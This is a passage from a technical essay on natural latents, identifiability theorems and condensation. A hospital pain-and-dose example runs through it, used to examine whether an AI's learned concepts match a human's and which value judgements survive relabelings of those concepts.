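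The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but the two medians may differ if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell compute that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, taken over all possible counts of heads.

A rough calculation explains the number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In those cases the median carries up to one bit of information, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

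With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound, because one of them is zero. The actual value is lower still, about 0.04 bits, because the exact bias predicts the median better than a second batch does.

This example demonstrates the theorem, but neither variable in it is a good natural latent. The median accounts for less than one bit of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. The bias contains too much information. It is a real number, so no finite batch determines it exactly, and its conditional entropy given a batch is infinite.

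*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a July 2026 analysis, measures the bias's redundancy error more leniently, as the information a second batch would add about the bias. This error is still about half a bit, however long the batches are, because doubling the sample halves the variance of the estimate. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch, but the rounded bias no longer explains everything the batches share.

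### When a natural latent exists

In the exact case, redundancy means that some function of X1 always equals some function of X2. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint between the observables. They state that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint. In the ward, the constraint is that the pain level in the report always matches the one in the chart.

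For discrete data, a diagram can settle the question. It lists every possible report on the left and every possible chart on the right, with a line between any report and chart that can occur together. The lines sort the documents into connected groups. A variable that can be read from either document must have the same value at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout a group. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) states in general terms that the functions two variables have in common are exactly the functions of the group label.

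The label is thus the largest redundant variable, and we only need to test mediation. If the observables are independent given the label, the label is a natural latent. Otherwise no exact natural latent exists, because it would also be the largest redundant variable and therefore isomorphic to the label. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) use this test for a problem in cryptography in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*.

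In the ward, reports of pain level 2 have lines only to charts of pain level 2, so there are four groups, labelled by P. Within a group, the wording of the report is independent of the dose on the chart, so P passes.

A small amount of noise can rule out an exact natural latent. Suppose the nurse enters a random pain level for one patient in a hundred. Any report can then occur with a chart of any level, so all the documents form one group and only a constant is exactly redundant. But a constant does not explain the roughly 1.92 bits of information the documents still share, so no exact natural latent exists. P is still a very good approximate one, because the report determines it and the chart leaves only about 0.076 bits of it unknown.

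*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) states the same two conditions in terms of information theory and describes the general problem, which is that pairs with a tiny total probability may be all that connects a diagram that would otherwise split into many groups.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) expresses the existence condition through three quantities, listed here from smallest to largest, an order that always holds: the Gács–Körner common information, which is the entropy of the largest redundant variable; the mutual information between the observables; and Wyner's common information, which is the least information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

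For the original report and chart, each of the three quantities is 2 bits. Now suppose each document records only whether the patient is in pain, both answers are equally common, and the documents disagree for one patient in ten. The three quantities are then 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. Nothing can be read from both documents with certainty, the documents share about half a bit statistically, and fully explaining that half bit requires nearly one bit.

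The problem is worse for continuous measurements. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that if X1 and X2 are jointly normal and imperfectly correlated, any exactly redundant latent is independent of both. Approximate latents exist, but the larger of their two errors cannot fall below a positive minimum, which approaches about a fifth of a bit as the correlation approaches 1.

One can also search a dataset for places where a natural latent is likely. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* recommends looking for three variables that each mediate between the other two. Suppose a relative's diary also records the pain level, along with remarks about the visit. Given any one of the three documents, the other two are then independent, because each contains P. If this holds exactly, a lemma used by Wang and colleagues guarantees that the group label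 is a natural latent. The approximate version allows latents with some randomness of their own. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026) proves that if such a latent exists, so does one without that randomness, with a total error larger by at most a constant factor.

### Choosing the observables

A latent is natural only relative to a particular pair of observables. The pain level is natural over the report and the chart, but it may not be natural over other pairs from the same patient.

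Suppose we split a single picture into one half showing the patient's face and another showing the infusion pump. In the simplified ward, pain and dose are independent, so the halves share no information and only a constant latent is natural. Pain fails redundancy because the pump half contains no information about it.

Two video frames a second apart both show the face and the pump, so they share information about pain and dose, and a mediator has to contain both. The natural latent is the pair (P, D), or any relabeling of its 16 joint states. It still determines pain, but a relabeling usually mixes pain and dose in a single number.

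The natural latent also depends on how far apart in time the observations are. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which part of the state persists while the rest is gradually scrambled. The persistent part is approximately a natural latent between an early observation and a late one. The natural latent of two reports written a month apart might be the patient's chronic condition, so someone who wants to relieve today's pain would need observations from today.

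Adding a third observable can remove a natural latent. In the previous section, a pump log that records only the dose helped identify the latents because it gave the dose an observable of its own. Here, adding the log leaves no natural latent. The report and the log are independent, so only a constant can be read from each of the three documents. A constant doesn't mediate, because the report and the chart share pain, and the chart and the log share the dose. One can still check the report and the chart as a pair. *A summary of condensation* compares natural latents with condensation, a related theory that also gives conditions under which two agents' models use the same latents.

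A more serious mistake for someone concerned with value is to choose two observables that share a distortion. Suppose that half of the patients at pain level 3 tell everyone that it is 2, and the nurse copies what they say. The natural latent is then the stated pain level, which passes the test with no error. Felt pain fails because each document leaves about 0.34 bits of it unknown, and because the documents repeat the same understatement and so still share 0.25 bits given the felt pain. An AI could have a latent that is isomorphic to stated pain and still miss most of the information that separates level 2 from level 3. Among patients at those two levels, a third of those who say 2 are really at level 3, so the stated level leaves unknown about 0.69 of the 1 bit needed to tell the levels apart.

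Dividing the data into many small observables also weakens the result. A single word of a report is rarely enough to determine the pain level, and a single flip of Carol's coin leaves about 0.81 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the median. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell consider a weaker form of redundancy, in which any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but their error bound then grows with the number of observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, which typically gives much better bounds.

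### When the agents disagree about the observables

The theorem assumes that the human and the AI have exactly the same distribution over X1 and X2. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that approximate agreement is not enough, at least when the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the disagreement.

In a hospital version of the counterexample, X1 is a scan consisting of a million random bits, and X2 is the file the hospital's archive returns for it. The human is almost certain that the archive returns a perfect copy. Under the AI's model, the archive is almost certainly broken and returns unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

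The divergence between the two distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits of information in the scan. But the scan is a natural latent for the human, and a constant, which contains no information, is a natural latent for the AI, both to within about a billionth of a bit.

Several commenters on the post doubted that this is a defect. The two agents have very different beliefs about the archive, and a short message can rightly change how someone understands a large system. On this view, the divergence is the wrong measure of agreement, and a human and an AI that learned from similar data may never differ in this way.

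*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial remedy. If a latent over a weighted mixture of several distributions stays approximately natural as the weights change, it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. Both latents in the archive example fail this test. With equal weights on the two views, the constant leaves about half a million shared bits unexplained, and the archived file leaves about half a million bits of the scan unknown.

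The agents can also settle such a disagreement by comparing just one scan with its archived file, since two unrelated files of a million random bits would almost never match.

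## Comparing the two guarantees: the same information or the same coordinates

When the generator is injective, any two models that fit the same data have latents that determine each other. The noise-free observation x fixes both models' latents, z = f⁻¹(x) and z′ = f′⁻¹(x), so anyone who knows z can generate x and compute z′ from it. This is true even when the remaining ambiguity includes every invertible map.

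So an identifiability theorem for such models restricts the coordinates, meaning the numbers in which a model expresses information, but adds nothing about what information the latent vector as a whole contains. It restricts which quantity each number represents, the order of the numbers, and each number's scale and zero point.

By contrast, the mediation and redundancy conditions for natural latents single out the pain level from everything in the report and the chart, but the uniqueness theorem allows any relabeling of it.

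### Cells and labels

Every variable sorts the possible outcomes into cells, where two outcomes share a cell if the variable has the same value in both. In the ward, an outcome is one report together with one chart. The pain level P sorts these pairs into four cells, each with probability ¼. The reversed scale 3 − P produces the same four cells but numbers them differently. "Some pain" merges three of the cells into one.

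The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is 0 exactly when every cell of X lies inside a single cell of Y, ignoring outcomes of probability zero. If H(X|Y) is also 0, X and Y divide the outcomes into the same cells, so two informationally isomorphic variables can differ only in how they label those cells.

Anything we can calculate from the cells and their probabilities is the same for both variables, including their entropy, the information they share with any third variable, and whether they are independent of it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe a use for which this is enough. To find out which of two observed variables causes the other, researchers fit a model with independent latents and test whether one observed variable is independent of one recovered latent. Replacing that latent with an invertible function of itself can't change the answer, so the test still works if the latent's units are unknown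 or even if its scale is scrambled, but not if the latent is mixed with another one.

The labels carry everything else. Suppose an AI codes pain levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 0, 3 and 1. Its latent is isomorphic to P, but:

- Order is lost, because the worst pain has the second-lowest code.
- Distance is lost, because levels 1 and 3 have neighbouring codes while levels 0 and 1 do not.
- The zero point is lost, because code 0 means mild pain.
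- Averages are lost, because levels 0 and 2 average to level 1, but their codes average to 2.5, which stands for nothing.

Isomorphism doesn't preserve causal direction either. Wentworth and Lorell draw mediation and redundancy with the arrow diagrams other researchers use for causes, but only to state how a given probability distribution factorizes. Suppose that in one hospital, felt pain causes both the patient's report and the nurse's separate assessment, which goes in the chart. In another, the nurse copies the number from the report into the chart. In both hospitals, the report and the chart are independent given the pain level, and the number is a natural latent with the same cells and the same probabilities. But altering the reports would change the charts only in the second hospital.

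### Whole vectors and single coordinates

The earlier 45-degree rotation replaced standardised pain p and dose d with u = (p + d)/√2 and v = (d − p)/√2. The rotation sends distinct points of the plane to distinct points, so the pair (u, v) has the same single-point cells as (p, d), and the two pairs are isomorphic.

The separate coordinates p and u do not carry the same information. A cell of p is a line along which pain is constant and the dose varies, while a cell of u is a diagonal line along which pain rises as the dose falls. When pain and dose are independent and normal, knowing u leaves half of the variance in pain unexplained and provides half a bit of information about pain.

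A model's coordinates therefore affect how much a reader can learn from each number alone. After a rotation, someone who uses the whole vector and can learn to decode it still has all the information, but someone who labels one coordinate "pain" may miss most of the information about pain.

For the earlier pair of video frames, in which pain and dose together form the natural latent, (u, v) qualifies just as (p, d) does. The uniqueness theorem allows either because it treats the natural latent as one undivided variable, but linear ICA excludes (u, v) when its assumptions hold.

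For the discrete pain level P, both guarantees allow the same 24 labelings. The natural latent over the report and the chart is P alone, up to relabeling. An identifiability theorem that leaves permutation and elementwise relabeling undetermined gives the same result once someone has worked out which latent is pain. The guarantees differ again when pain is continuous. If both models' maps are continuous, an elementwise ambiguity can only stretch the pain scale or reverse it. Natural-latent uniqueness doesn't assume continuity, so it also permits a function that cuts the scale into pieces and shuffles them.

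### Recovering shared information as a block

One family of identifiability theorems reaches nearly the same conclusion as the uniqueness result for natural latents. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies several views of the same case, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test of one patient. Each view is a smooth invertible function of some of the latents. The latents that affect every view in a chosen set are the "content" of that set, and the rest are "style".

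Their method trains one encoder per view, a network that turns the view into a few numbers. Training penalizes the encoders for giving different outputs for the same patient and rewards them for spreading their outputs as evenly as possible over a fixed range. The penalty forces the report's encoder to ignore the wording, because the chart's encoder has no way to match it. The reward prevents a trivial solution in which both encoders always output the same constant. Yao and colleagues prove that at the optimum each encoder outputs a smooth invertible function of the content, so its output contains "all and only" the information about the content. The basic theorem assumes that the number of shared latents is known, and an extended version drops this assumption.

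In natural-latent terms, agreement between the encoders is redundancy, and the reward for spread pushes them towards the largest redundant variable. But Yao and colleagues' theorem doesn't require mediation. Suppose sedation makes a patient's handwriting shaky, with some randomness. Among patients with the same pain, shaky reports then tend to accompany higher doses on the chart. Pain no longer explains everything the documents share, so it isn't a natural latent. It can still be recovered, because the theorem allows the latents to depend on one another as long as nearly every combination of values remains possible.

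In return, the theorem needs continuous latents and views that are smooth and free of unexplained noise. The paper lists discrete variables among the gaps between its theory and practice. The theorem also covers only encoders that reach the optimum of this objective. The mediation theorem covers a wider range of AIs. Pain is still redundant over the two documents, so any set of AI latents that mediates between them determines pain, however the AI was built. Without naturalness, though, pain need not determine the AI's latents, even if they contain only what they need to mediate.

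The experiments measure information and coordinates separately. On synthetic data with independent latents, Yao and colleagues used a flexible regression to predict the true latents from the learned representation. The regression explained almost all of the variation in the shared latents and almost none in the others. Because such a regression can undo a smooth mixing of coordinates, a high score shows only that the representation contains the information. Yao and colleagues warn that a style variable can also score high just because it depends on the content.

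They tested the coordinates with a disentanglement score, which is highest when each learned coordinate tracks a single true latent. Their method scored 0.42 out of 1 on one set of images and 0.30 on another, against 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier method. These scores can't be compared directly with the results of the synthetic test, which used different data, but at 0.42 the learned coordinates still mix the true latents a great deal.

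### What each guarantee assumes

| | Identifiability theorem | Natural-latent uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Does it presuppose a true latent? | Not to compare two fits, but yes to call the result the patient's real pain | No, it compares latents in two agents' models |
| What must the human and the AI agree on? | The distribution of all modelled observables, and a model class that contains both of their models | The distribution of two observables |
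| Must the generator be injective? | Usually | No, but each observable alone must determine the latent |
| Does it need interventions? | Some theorems do | No |
| Does it need a split of the observables? | Only some theorems, such as those for several views | Yes, and both agents must use the same split |
| Can the latent fail to exist? | The model class assumes that the latents exist | Yes, and a little noise is enough to rule out an exact one |
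| Does it suit discrete or continuous variables? | Mostly continuous, with separate theorems for discrete latents | Discrete ones, since continuous ones usually allow only approximate versions |
| What does it leave open? | A stated set of invertible maps | Every relabeling of a single latent |

On the first row, Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that anyone who speaks of recovering the true latents makes the philosophical assumption that the latents are objectively real and that the model class contains the process that produced the data. Their own theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it only relates two parameter settings that give the same distribution. They prefer to ask whether all equivalent fits give the same answer to the task at hand.

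The requirement of a shared model class is a bigger problem for someone who cares about human values. An identifiability theorem connects the AI's pain coordinate to the human's only if the human's model, which has pain as a latent, belongs to that class. Suppose the theorem assumes independent latents, but the human thinks of pain and dose as correlated, as a nurse would. Two AIs trained under that assumption would agree on a pair of independent latents, but neither has to be what the human means by pain.

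If the generator is flexible, a model that assumes independent latents can fit the data well even when the true latents are correlated. The construction attributed to Darmois can turn correlated continuous latents into independent ones, and a suitable generator then produces the same observations from them. So the independence assumption has to come from knowledge of the ward.

The two conditions on a natural latent are easier to check, because they concern a distribution that the human can write down. The human calculates how well the report and the chart each determine pain, and how much information the two documents still share once pain is known. This calculation relies on the human's model of how pain relates to the documents, and that model may be wrong about the patient. But the theorem requires little of the AI beyond agreement on the two observables and latents that mediate between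 them. The AI's latents need not be independent, continuous or few in number.

Redundancy is in one respect a stronger requirement than injectivity, which requires only that all the observations together determine the latents. But redundancy applies only to the pain level, not the other latents.

### Information that the natural latent omits

The natural latent over the report and the chart contains no information about the dose, which only the chart records. Each cell of P contains charts with all four doses in equal proportion, so knowing P does not reduce the 2 bits of uncertainty about the dose. Relabeling renumbers the cells without splitting them, so none of the 24 versions of P can distinguish a heavily sedated patient from one who is comfortable without the drug.

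Suppose the human wants patients to be free of pain on the lowest possible dose. The natural latent contains nothing for the dose part of that wish to refer to, and learning the correct pain scale from a thousand labelled patients would not help express it. The AI may well have a latent for the dose, since it can model the chart in any amount of detail, but natural-latent uniqueness doesn't guarantee that it does.

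Identifiability theorems can sometimes guarantee the recovery of latents that only one view contains. Yao and colleagues show this for latents that are independent of the shared ones. In the continuous ward, one would first recover pain from the two documents, then look for a second variable in the chart that is independent of pain and, together with pain, determines the rest of the chart.

For a single continuous dose, this variable must be a function of the dose alone. At each pain level it is a continuous invertible function of the dose, so it either keeps the order of doses or reverses it. Suppose it keeps the order. Because the dose and the new variable are both independent of pain, the dose at the 90th percentile maps to the new variable's 90th percentile at every pain level. The same is true of every other percentile, so the value assigned to each dose doesn't depend on pain. The function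 also can't keep the order at some pain levels and reverse it at others, because it would have to jump in between.

The argument fails if there are four discrete dose levels, because no smoothness condition then prevents a discrete code from renumbering the doses differently at each pain level. It also fails in a hospital where sicker patients get larger doses, because the dose is then not independent of pain.

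Another observable can help when the latents aren't independent. The chart and a pump log both record the dose, so the dose is shared information for that pair. Yao and colleagues also prove that overlaps between recovered blocks can be recovered. If one pair of views shares pain and dose, and another pair shares pain and heart rate, then pain can be isolated as the only latent in both blocks, even if the three latents aren't independent.

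The same strategy works with natural latents one pair of documents at a time. P is the natural latent over the report and the chart, and D is the natural latent over the chart and the log. But no natural latent exists over all three documents, as the previous section showed. A single theory of all three must therefore allow several latents, each shared by some of the documents.

### Condensation

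Sam Eisenstat proposed such a theory, condensation, in 2025. It starts from any number of given variables, which serve as the observables here, and divides their information among latents according to which variables each latent is relevant to.

*Condensation* (2025), Demski's review of the theory, explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerks answer from a set of notebooks. Each notebook carries a tag for every question it is relevant to. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with at least one of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible in total, whatever combination of questions comes up.

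Suppose the questions are "What does the report contain?", "What does the chart contain?" and "What does the pump log contain?" One could copy each document into its own notebook. A visitor who asks about the chart and the log would then cost 4 bits for the chart and 2 for the log, although the two together contain only 4 bits, because the dose is in both notebooks. A better library has three notebooks:

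| Notebook | Tags | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pain level | Report, chart | 2 bits |
| Dose | Chart, log | 2 bits |
| Wording of the report | Report | However many bits the wording takes |

A question about the chart and the log now requires 4 bits. For every combination of questions, the number of bits required exactly equals the information in the documents they concern.

In the formal theory, the notebooks are latents. Write Y_A for the latent tagged with the set of observables A. The latents tagged with an observable must together determine it. The cost of a question about a set of observables B, called the conditioned score, is

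score(B) = sum of H(Y_A | latents whose tag sets strictly contain A), over all A that overlap B

The conditioning is there because a clerk who fetches a narrowly tagged notebook also fetches every notebook that has all the same tags plus others, so the narrow notebook doesn't need to repeat their contents. The score is never less than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables asked about. A condensation is perfect when the two are equal for every B.

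Eisenstat proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold, which closely resemble redundancy and mediation. Each latent must be a function of each observable in its tag set taken alone, and any dependence between latents must run through latents with larger tag sets. The library above meets both conditions. The report and the chart each determine the pain level, the chart and the log each determine the dose, and pain is independent of dose and of the wording.

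### What two condensations must agree on

Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to two models that are perfect condensations of the same observables. It shows that each latent in one model is a function of the other model's latent with the same tags, together with the other model's latents that have those tags and more.

In the ward with three documents, only a constant can be read from all three, so nothing lies above pain or dose. The human's pain latent is therefore a function of the AI's pain latent alone, and vice versa, and the same is true of dose. This leaves 24 labelings of pain and 24 of dose, or 576 combinations. If pain and dose formed a single natural latent, as they do over two video frames, there would be the 21 trillion labelings counted earlier. The tags also identify which latent is which, since both agents know which documents they are talking about.

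If we remove the pump log, the dose is tagged with the chart alone and pain lies above it. The theorem then guarantees only that the AI's dose latent and its pain latent together determine the human's dose. The AI may renumber the four doses differently at each pain level, which allows 24⁴, or 331,776, versions of the dose code. Natural latents provide even less, since they leave the dose out altogether. Demski likewise notes that condensation includes latents that bear on a single observable, while the theory of natural latents seems to exclude them. Condensation covers the dose because it requires the AI's latents to determine the chart completely, not just to explain what the chart shares with the report.

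The subset condition produced the same pattern for identifiability theorems. The two theories rest on different assumptions, but in this example both support including an observable that only the latent of interest affects, so that this latent can be read on its own.

The uniqueness of natural latents follows as a special case of the agreement theorem. If a latent Λ is natural over the report and the chart, we can tag it with both and put each complete document in its own notebook below it. The total entropy of everything we read is then H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ). By mediation, this equals the joint entropy of Λ and the two documents, and by redundancy, Λ adds nothing to the entropy of the documents, so the total is H(X1, X2). For the same reason, the entropy we read to answer a question about one document is exactly the entropy of that document. The condensation is therefore perfect. No latent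 can lie above Λ, which already has every tag, so two natural latents over the same documents must be functions of each other.

### When concepts do not come apart

Condensation offers a way to separate pain and dose into different concepts without assuming anything about the generator. But it separates concepts only by their tags. If the report and the chart both record the pain's intensity and its unpleasantness, the two have the same tags and end up in one latent. The AI may then relabel their joint values in any way, just as it could with a single natural latent. Separating them would require a document that records only one of them.

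Perfect condensation also fails easily. In the earlier example where 80% of the patients in severe pain get a high dose, compared with 20% of the rest, pain and dose share about 0.28 bits. To answer a question about the report and the log, the clerk fetches that many more bits than necessary, because the shared part comes with both the pain notebook and the dose notebook. A notebook with all three tags can't hold the shared part, since neither the report nor the log reveals it with certainty. No other arrangement is perfect either.

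Some observables don't even allow a good approximation. Demski's explanation is that interaction information, a measure of what three variables have in common, can be negative. For example, suppose two nurses each independently record yes or no with equal probability, and a third document records whether they agree. Any two of the documents determine the third, but no two share any information, so there is nothing to put in a common notebook. Reading three separate notebooks takes 3 bits, although the documents together contain only 2, and any other arrangement requires reading more bits than necessary for some other question.

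Demski has two further reservations that matter for real AI systems. The theory accounts for the effort of retrieving information but not the effort of computing with it. The results also depend on a rule that a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, which looks artificial. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to have the organization recommended in the theory, so anyone relying on the agreement theorem has to establish that the AI's latents score well.

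Eisenstat has since looked for conditions that are easier to meet. *Research directions in condensation* (2026), his survey of open problems, defines an almost perfect condensation, in which any sufficiently large group of the observables in a latent's tag set must nearly determine the latent, but individual observables need not. His example uses several dice of unknown bias. Each observation is the sum of a roll of two of the dice, which reveals very little about either bias, but many sums together determine each bias well. For suitable numbers of dice and sums, the biases form an almost perfect condensation.

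How closely two such condensations match depends on how much the tag sets differ within each model. Eisenstat calls a model well separated if any two of its tag sets differ by more than the number of observables needed to recover a latent. He describes three outcomes but has not yet published full proofs. If both models are well separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents matches a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent is still determined by a small set of latents in the other model, but there may be no pairing.

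The trouble probably arises with concepts at similar scales. Eisenstat mentions a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's position and shape and others for its branches. If a branch makes up much of the visible tree, the two kinds of latent relate to nearly the same parts of the picture, and the model isn't well separated.

He also considers a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by a random step at each moment. A model can record its value at some midpoint, then at a midpoint of each half, and so on. Two modellers who choose different midpoints both describe the walk efficiently, but no latent in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Instead, a few latents in one model together nearly determine each latent in the other. If a patient's pain drifted in this way over a month, the human might think of the pain on the 15th while the AI stored the pain on the 13th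 and the 18th. Attaching a value to the human's latent would then require combining several of the AI's, and even the best combination would leave some uncertainty.

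## Testing whether an ambiguity changes a judgement of value

To test an ambiguity, one writes the value claim as a function of the latent, replaces the latent with its transformed version, and checks whether any verdict changes. For example, "less pain is better" becomes the utility function U(p) = −p, where p is the amount of pain and higher utility is better. If the AI's pain coordinate is 2p, applying U to it gives −2p, which ranks outcomes in the same order. If the coordinate is −p, applying U gives p, which reverses the ranking.

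The observables don't determine which of the remaining transformations relates the AI's latent to the human's, so the claim must hold under all of them. If any one of them reverses even one choice, the guarantee is inadequate for that claim.

### Tasks on which all fits agree

Xi and Bloem-Reddy state this test for any use of a latent variable model. They describe a task with two functions. One selects points in latent space, usually by inferring the latents behind some observations, and the other calculates an output from those points and the model. A task is identifiable if any two models that fit the same data equally well give the same output. To test this, one transforms the model by each remaining ambiguity, lets the selected points move with it, and checks whether the output changes.

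When standardised pain and dose are determined only up to a rotation, each patient's point can lie anywhere on a circle around the average patient. The ambiguity does not affect a task if its output is constant on every such circle. Finding the most unusual patients meets this condition because it depends only on distance from the centre, which rotation preserves (p² + d² = u² + v²). Finding the patients in most pain does not, because pain varies around the circle.

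The effect of an ambiguity also depends on how an instruction specifies a latent value. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to bring the pain coordinate to 2. Two equivalent models will generally decode that number into different pictures, because it has meaning only within a particular model. If the hospital instead says "bring this patient's pain to the level in that earlier video", each model can convert the video into its own coordinates. This instruction keeps its meaning under any invertible change of the pain scale, as long as the coordinate contains only pain.

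Instructions to change a latent by a fixed amount are even more sensitive to the ambiguity. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider shifting an inferred latent by δ and decoding the result. Two models related by T produce the same picture only if T(z + δ) = T(z) + δ. If this holds for every z and δ, setting z = 0 gives T(δ) = T(0) + δ, so T can only add a constant. Even a change of units therefore changes what "reduce pain by one" means.

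### Carrying the utility along or leaving it behind

Kori and Russo give a condition under which relabeling a model is harmless. Let T turn the states of one model into the states of another, and let U and Ũ be the two models' utility functions over actions a and states s. The condition is

Ũ(a, T(s)) = U(a, s)

The second model must give each transformed state the same value that the first model gives the original state. With the reversed pain scale Λ = 3 − P, the human's utility −P becomes Λ − 3. A patient at pain level 3 has Λ = 0 and a utility of −3 in both models. If the engineer instead applies the old formula to the new latent, the utility is −Λ = P − 3, and the same patient gets 0, the highest utility available.

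Kori and Russo argue that if the utilities, the effects of actions, and the encoding and decoding of observations all respect the same T, then corresponding policies have the same expected total utility, so the best policy in one model corresponds to the best policy in the other. If the utility does not respect T, matching latents do not guarantee which actions the AI will choose.

The philosopher Jacob Nebel makes a related distinction between real changes in well-being and changes in the unit that represents it. Every pain score at a clinic doubles if every patient's pain doubles, or if the clinic replaces its 10-point scale with a 20-point one. Only the first change makes patients much worse off, but a utility function written for the old scale shows the same large loss in both cases.

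Constants in a rule also need checking when the scale changes. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) discusses rules of the form y = αx. Suppose a ward gives 3 milligrams of a drug per point of pain. On the 20-point scale, a constant of 1.5 keeps every patient's dose the same, but leaving it at 3 doubles the doses. If the scale's zero point moves as well, no single constant can preserve the dose at every pain level.

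### Swaps, reversals and mixtures

The danger therefore arises when the engineer applies U to a coordinate without translating it. Suppose a patient would have pain 2 with a drug at dose 6 and pain 7 without it. The human prefers the drug. The table shows what an AI would choose if it minimized each of several coordinates that an engineer might take for pain.

| Coordinate taken for pain | With the drug | Without the drug | The AI's choice |
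|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 7 | Drug |
| d (swapped) | 6 | 0 | No drug |
| −p (reversed) | −2 | −7 | No drug |
| p + d (mixed) | 8 | 7 | No drug |
| p − d (mixed) | −4 | 7 | Drug |

After a swap, the AI minimizes the dose and has no reason to treat anyone. After a reversal, it maximizes pain, so it would also favour actions that hurt patients in other ways.

With p + d, the AI trades pain against dose at a fixed rate, giving the drug only if each unit of dose removes more than one unit of pain. Here six units of dose remove only five units of pain, so the AI withholds it. With 2p + 3d − 1, each unit of dose would have to remove more than 1.5 units of pain.

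With p − d, the AI chooses correctly in this case, so an engineer who tested only this choice would find nothing wrong. But the AI would keep raising the dose of a patient who was no longer in pain. It would do so even if the drug caused pain, as long as each unit of dose added less than one unit of pain.

Mixing is harmless when the dose is the same under every option. An AI choosing between two bandages could minimize p + d, because the dose adds the same constant to both scores.

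For the discrete pain level P, one can count how many of the 24 relabelings preserve a claim. Only the one that keeps the original order preserves "Less pain is better." Six preserve "No pain is best, and all other levels are equally bad," because they keep the code 0 for no pain and can assign the other codes in any order. All 24 preserve "These two patients should be in equal pain," if the same code applies to both patients.

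### A change of scale and a gamble

Suppose the engineer has found the right coordinate and the right direction, but the AI's scale is p² instead of the pain level p. When p is zero or more, p² rises with p, so "less is better" still ranks outcomes correctly when there is no uncertainty about them.

Suppose one treatment leaves a patient with a pain of 5 for certain, while another gives an even chance of 0 or 9. A human who wants to minimize expected pain compares 5 with (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 and chooses the gamble. After squaring, the AI compares 25 with (0 + 81)/2 = 40.5 and chooses the certain pain of 5. Squaring widens the gaps between high pain levels, so the worst outcome counts for more.

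Changing the unit and zero point does not affect which option is better. If the AI's coordinate is ap + b, with a > 0, the averages become 5a + b and 4.5a + b, so the gamble is still better.

No other change of scale preserves every choice of this kind. Let h be a change of scale that does. A certain pain of x, somewhere between 0 and 9, has the same expected pain as a gamble with probability x/9 of pain 9 and no pain otherwise. The new scale must also rate them equally, so

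h(x) = (x/9)·h(9) + (1 − x/9)·h(0)

This is the equation of a straight line in x. In general, preferences over gambles determine a utility function up to a positive affine map, which multiplies the function by a positive constant and adds a constant. This result is due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to show how much such preferences reveal.

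This turns the test into a calculation. A claim about expected utility survives a transformation T exactly when

U(T(z)) = a·U(z) + b, with a > 0

For an affine ambiguity, the coordinate that the engineer takes for pain is m₁p + m₂d + b₁, so U(T(z)) = −m₁p − m₂d − b₁. If pain and dose can vary separately, this has the required form only when m₂ is zero, so that the coordinate doesn't depend on dose, and m₁ is positive, so that it increases with pain.

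Squared pain could still be the right thing to minimize. Many people would accept a certain pain of 5 to avoid an even chance of 9, and their own utility function might well be −p². But a guarantee "up to an increasing function" fixes only the order of pain levels, which doesn't determine the AI's attitude to risk. For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons between outcomes, which reveal only their order, are not enough to determine the best policy when chance is involved.

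Some claims about groups don't involve means. Suppose three patients on one ward have pain levels of 0, 5 and 6, and three on another ward have 4 each. The first ward has the lower mean, 3.67 against 4, but squaring the pain levels gives it the higher mean, 20.3 against 16. Its median is higher on both scales, 5 against 4 before squaring and 25 against 16 after, so squaring doesn't change which ward has the higher median pain.

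### Two patients, two scales

Suppose a staffing change lowers patient A's pain from 4 to 2 and raises patient B's from 3 to 6. Total pain rises from 7 to 8, so someone who wants to minimize the total would oppose the change. If we double A's scale, A's pain falls from 8 to 4 and the total falls from 11 to 10, so the same change looks like an improvement. The doubling removes no information from either patient's scale, and the scales still show that A is better off and B is worse off.

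An AI could easily measure the two patients' pain on separate scales. If one video shows both patients, a model may store their pain in two coordinates, and if the theorem leaves rescaling open, each coordinate can have its own unit. An AI that applies one encoder to a separate video of each patient puts both on the same scale, but equal numbers need not mean equally bad pain if the patients express it differently.

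The economist Amartya Sen developed a theory for comparisons of this kind. As Nebel describes it, Sen's framework converts a list of everyone's utility functions into a ranking of outcomes for the group. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976) explain that an invariance axiom defines how far individual utilities are measurable and comparable. The axiom specifies which changes to the utility functions must leave the group's ranking unchanged, so the same kind of test applies to judgements about many people.

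Different judgements about the group require different things of the scales:

- If every patient has less pain, the outcome is better on any set of increasing scales, even if each patient has a separate one.
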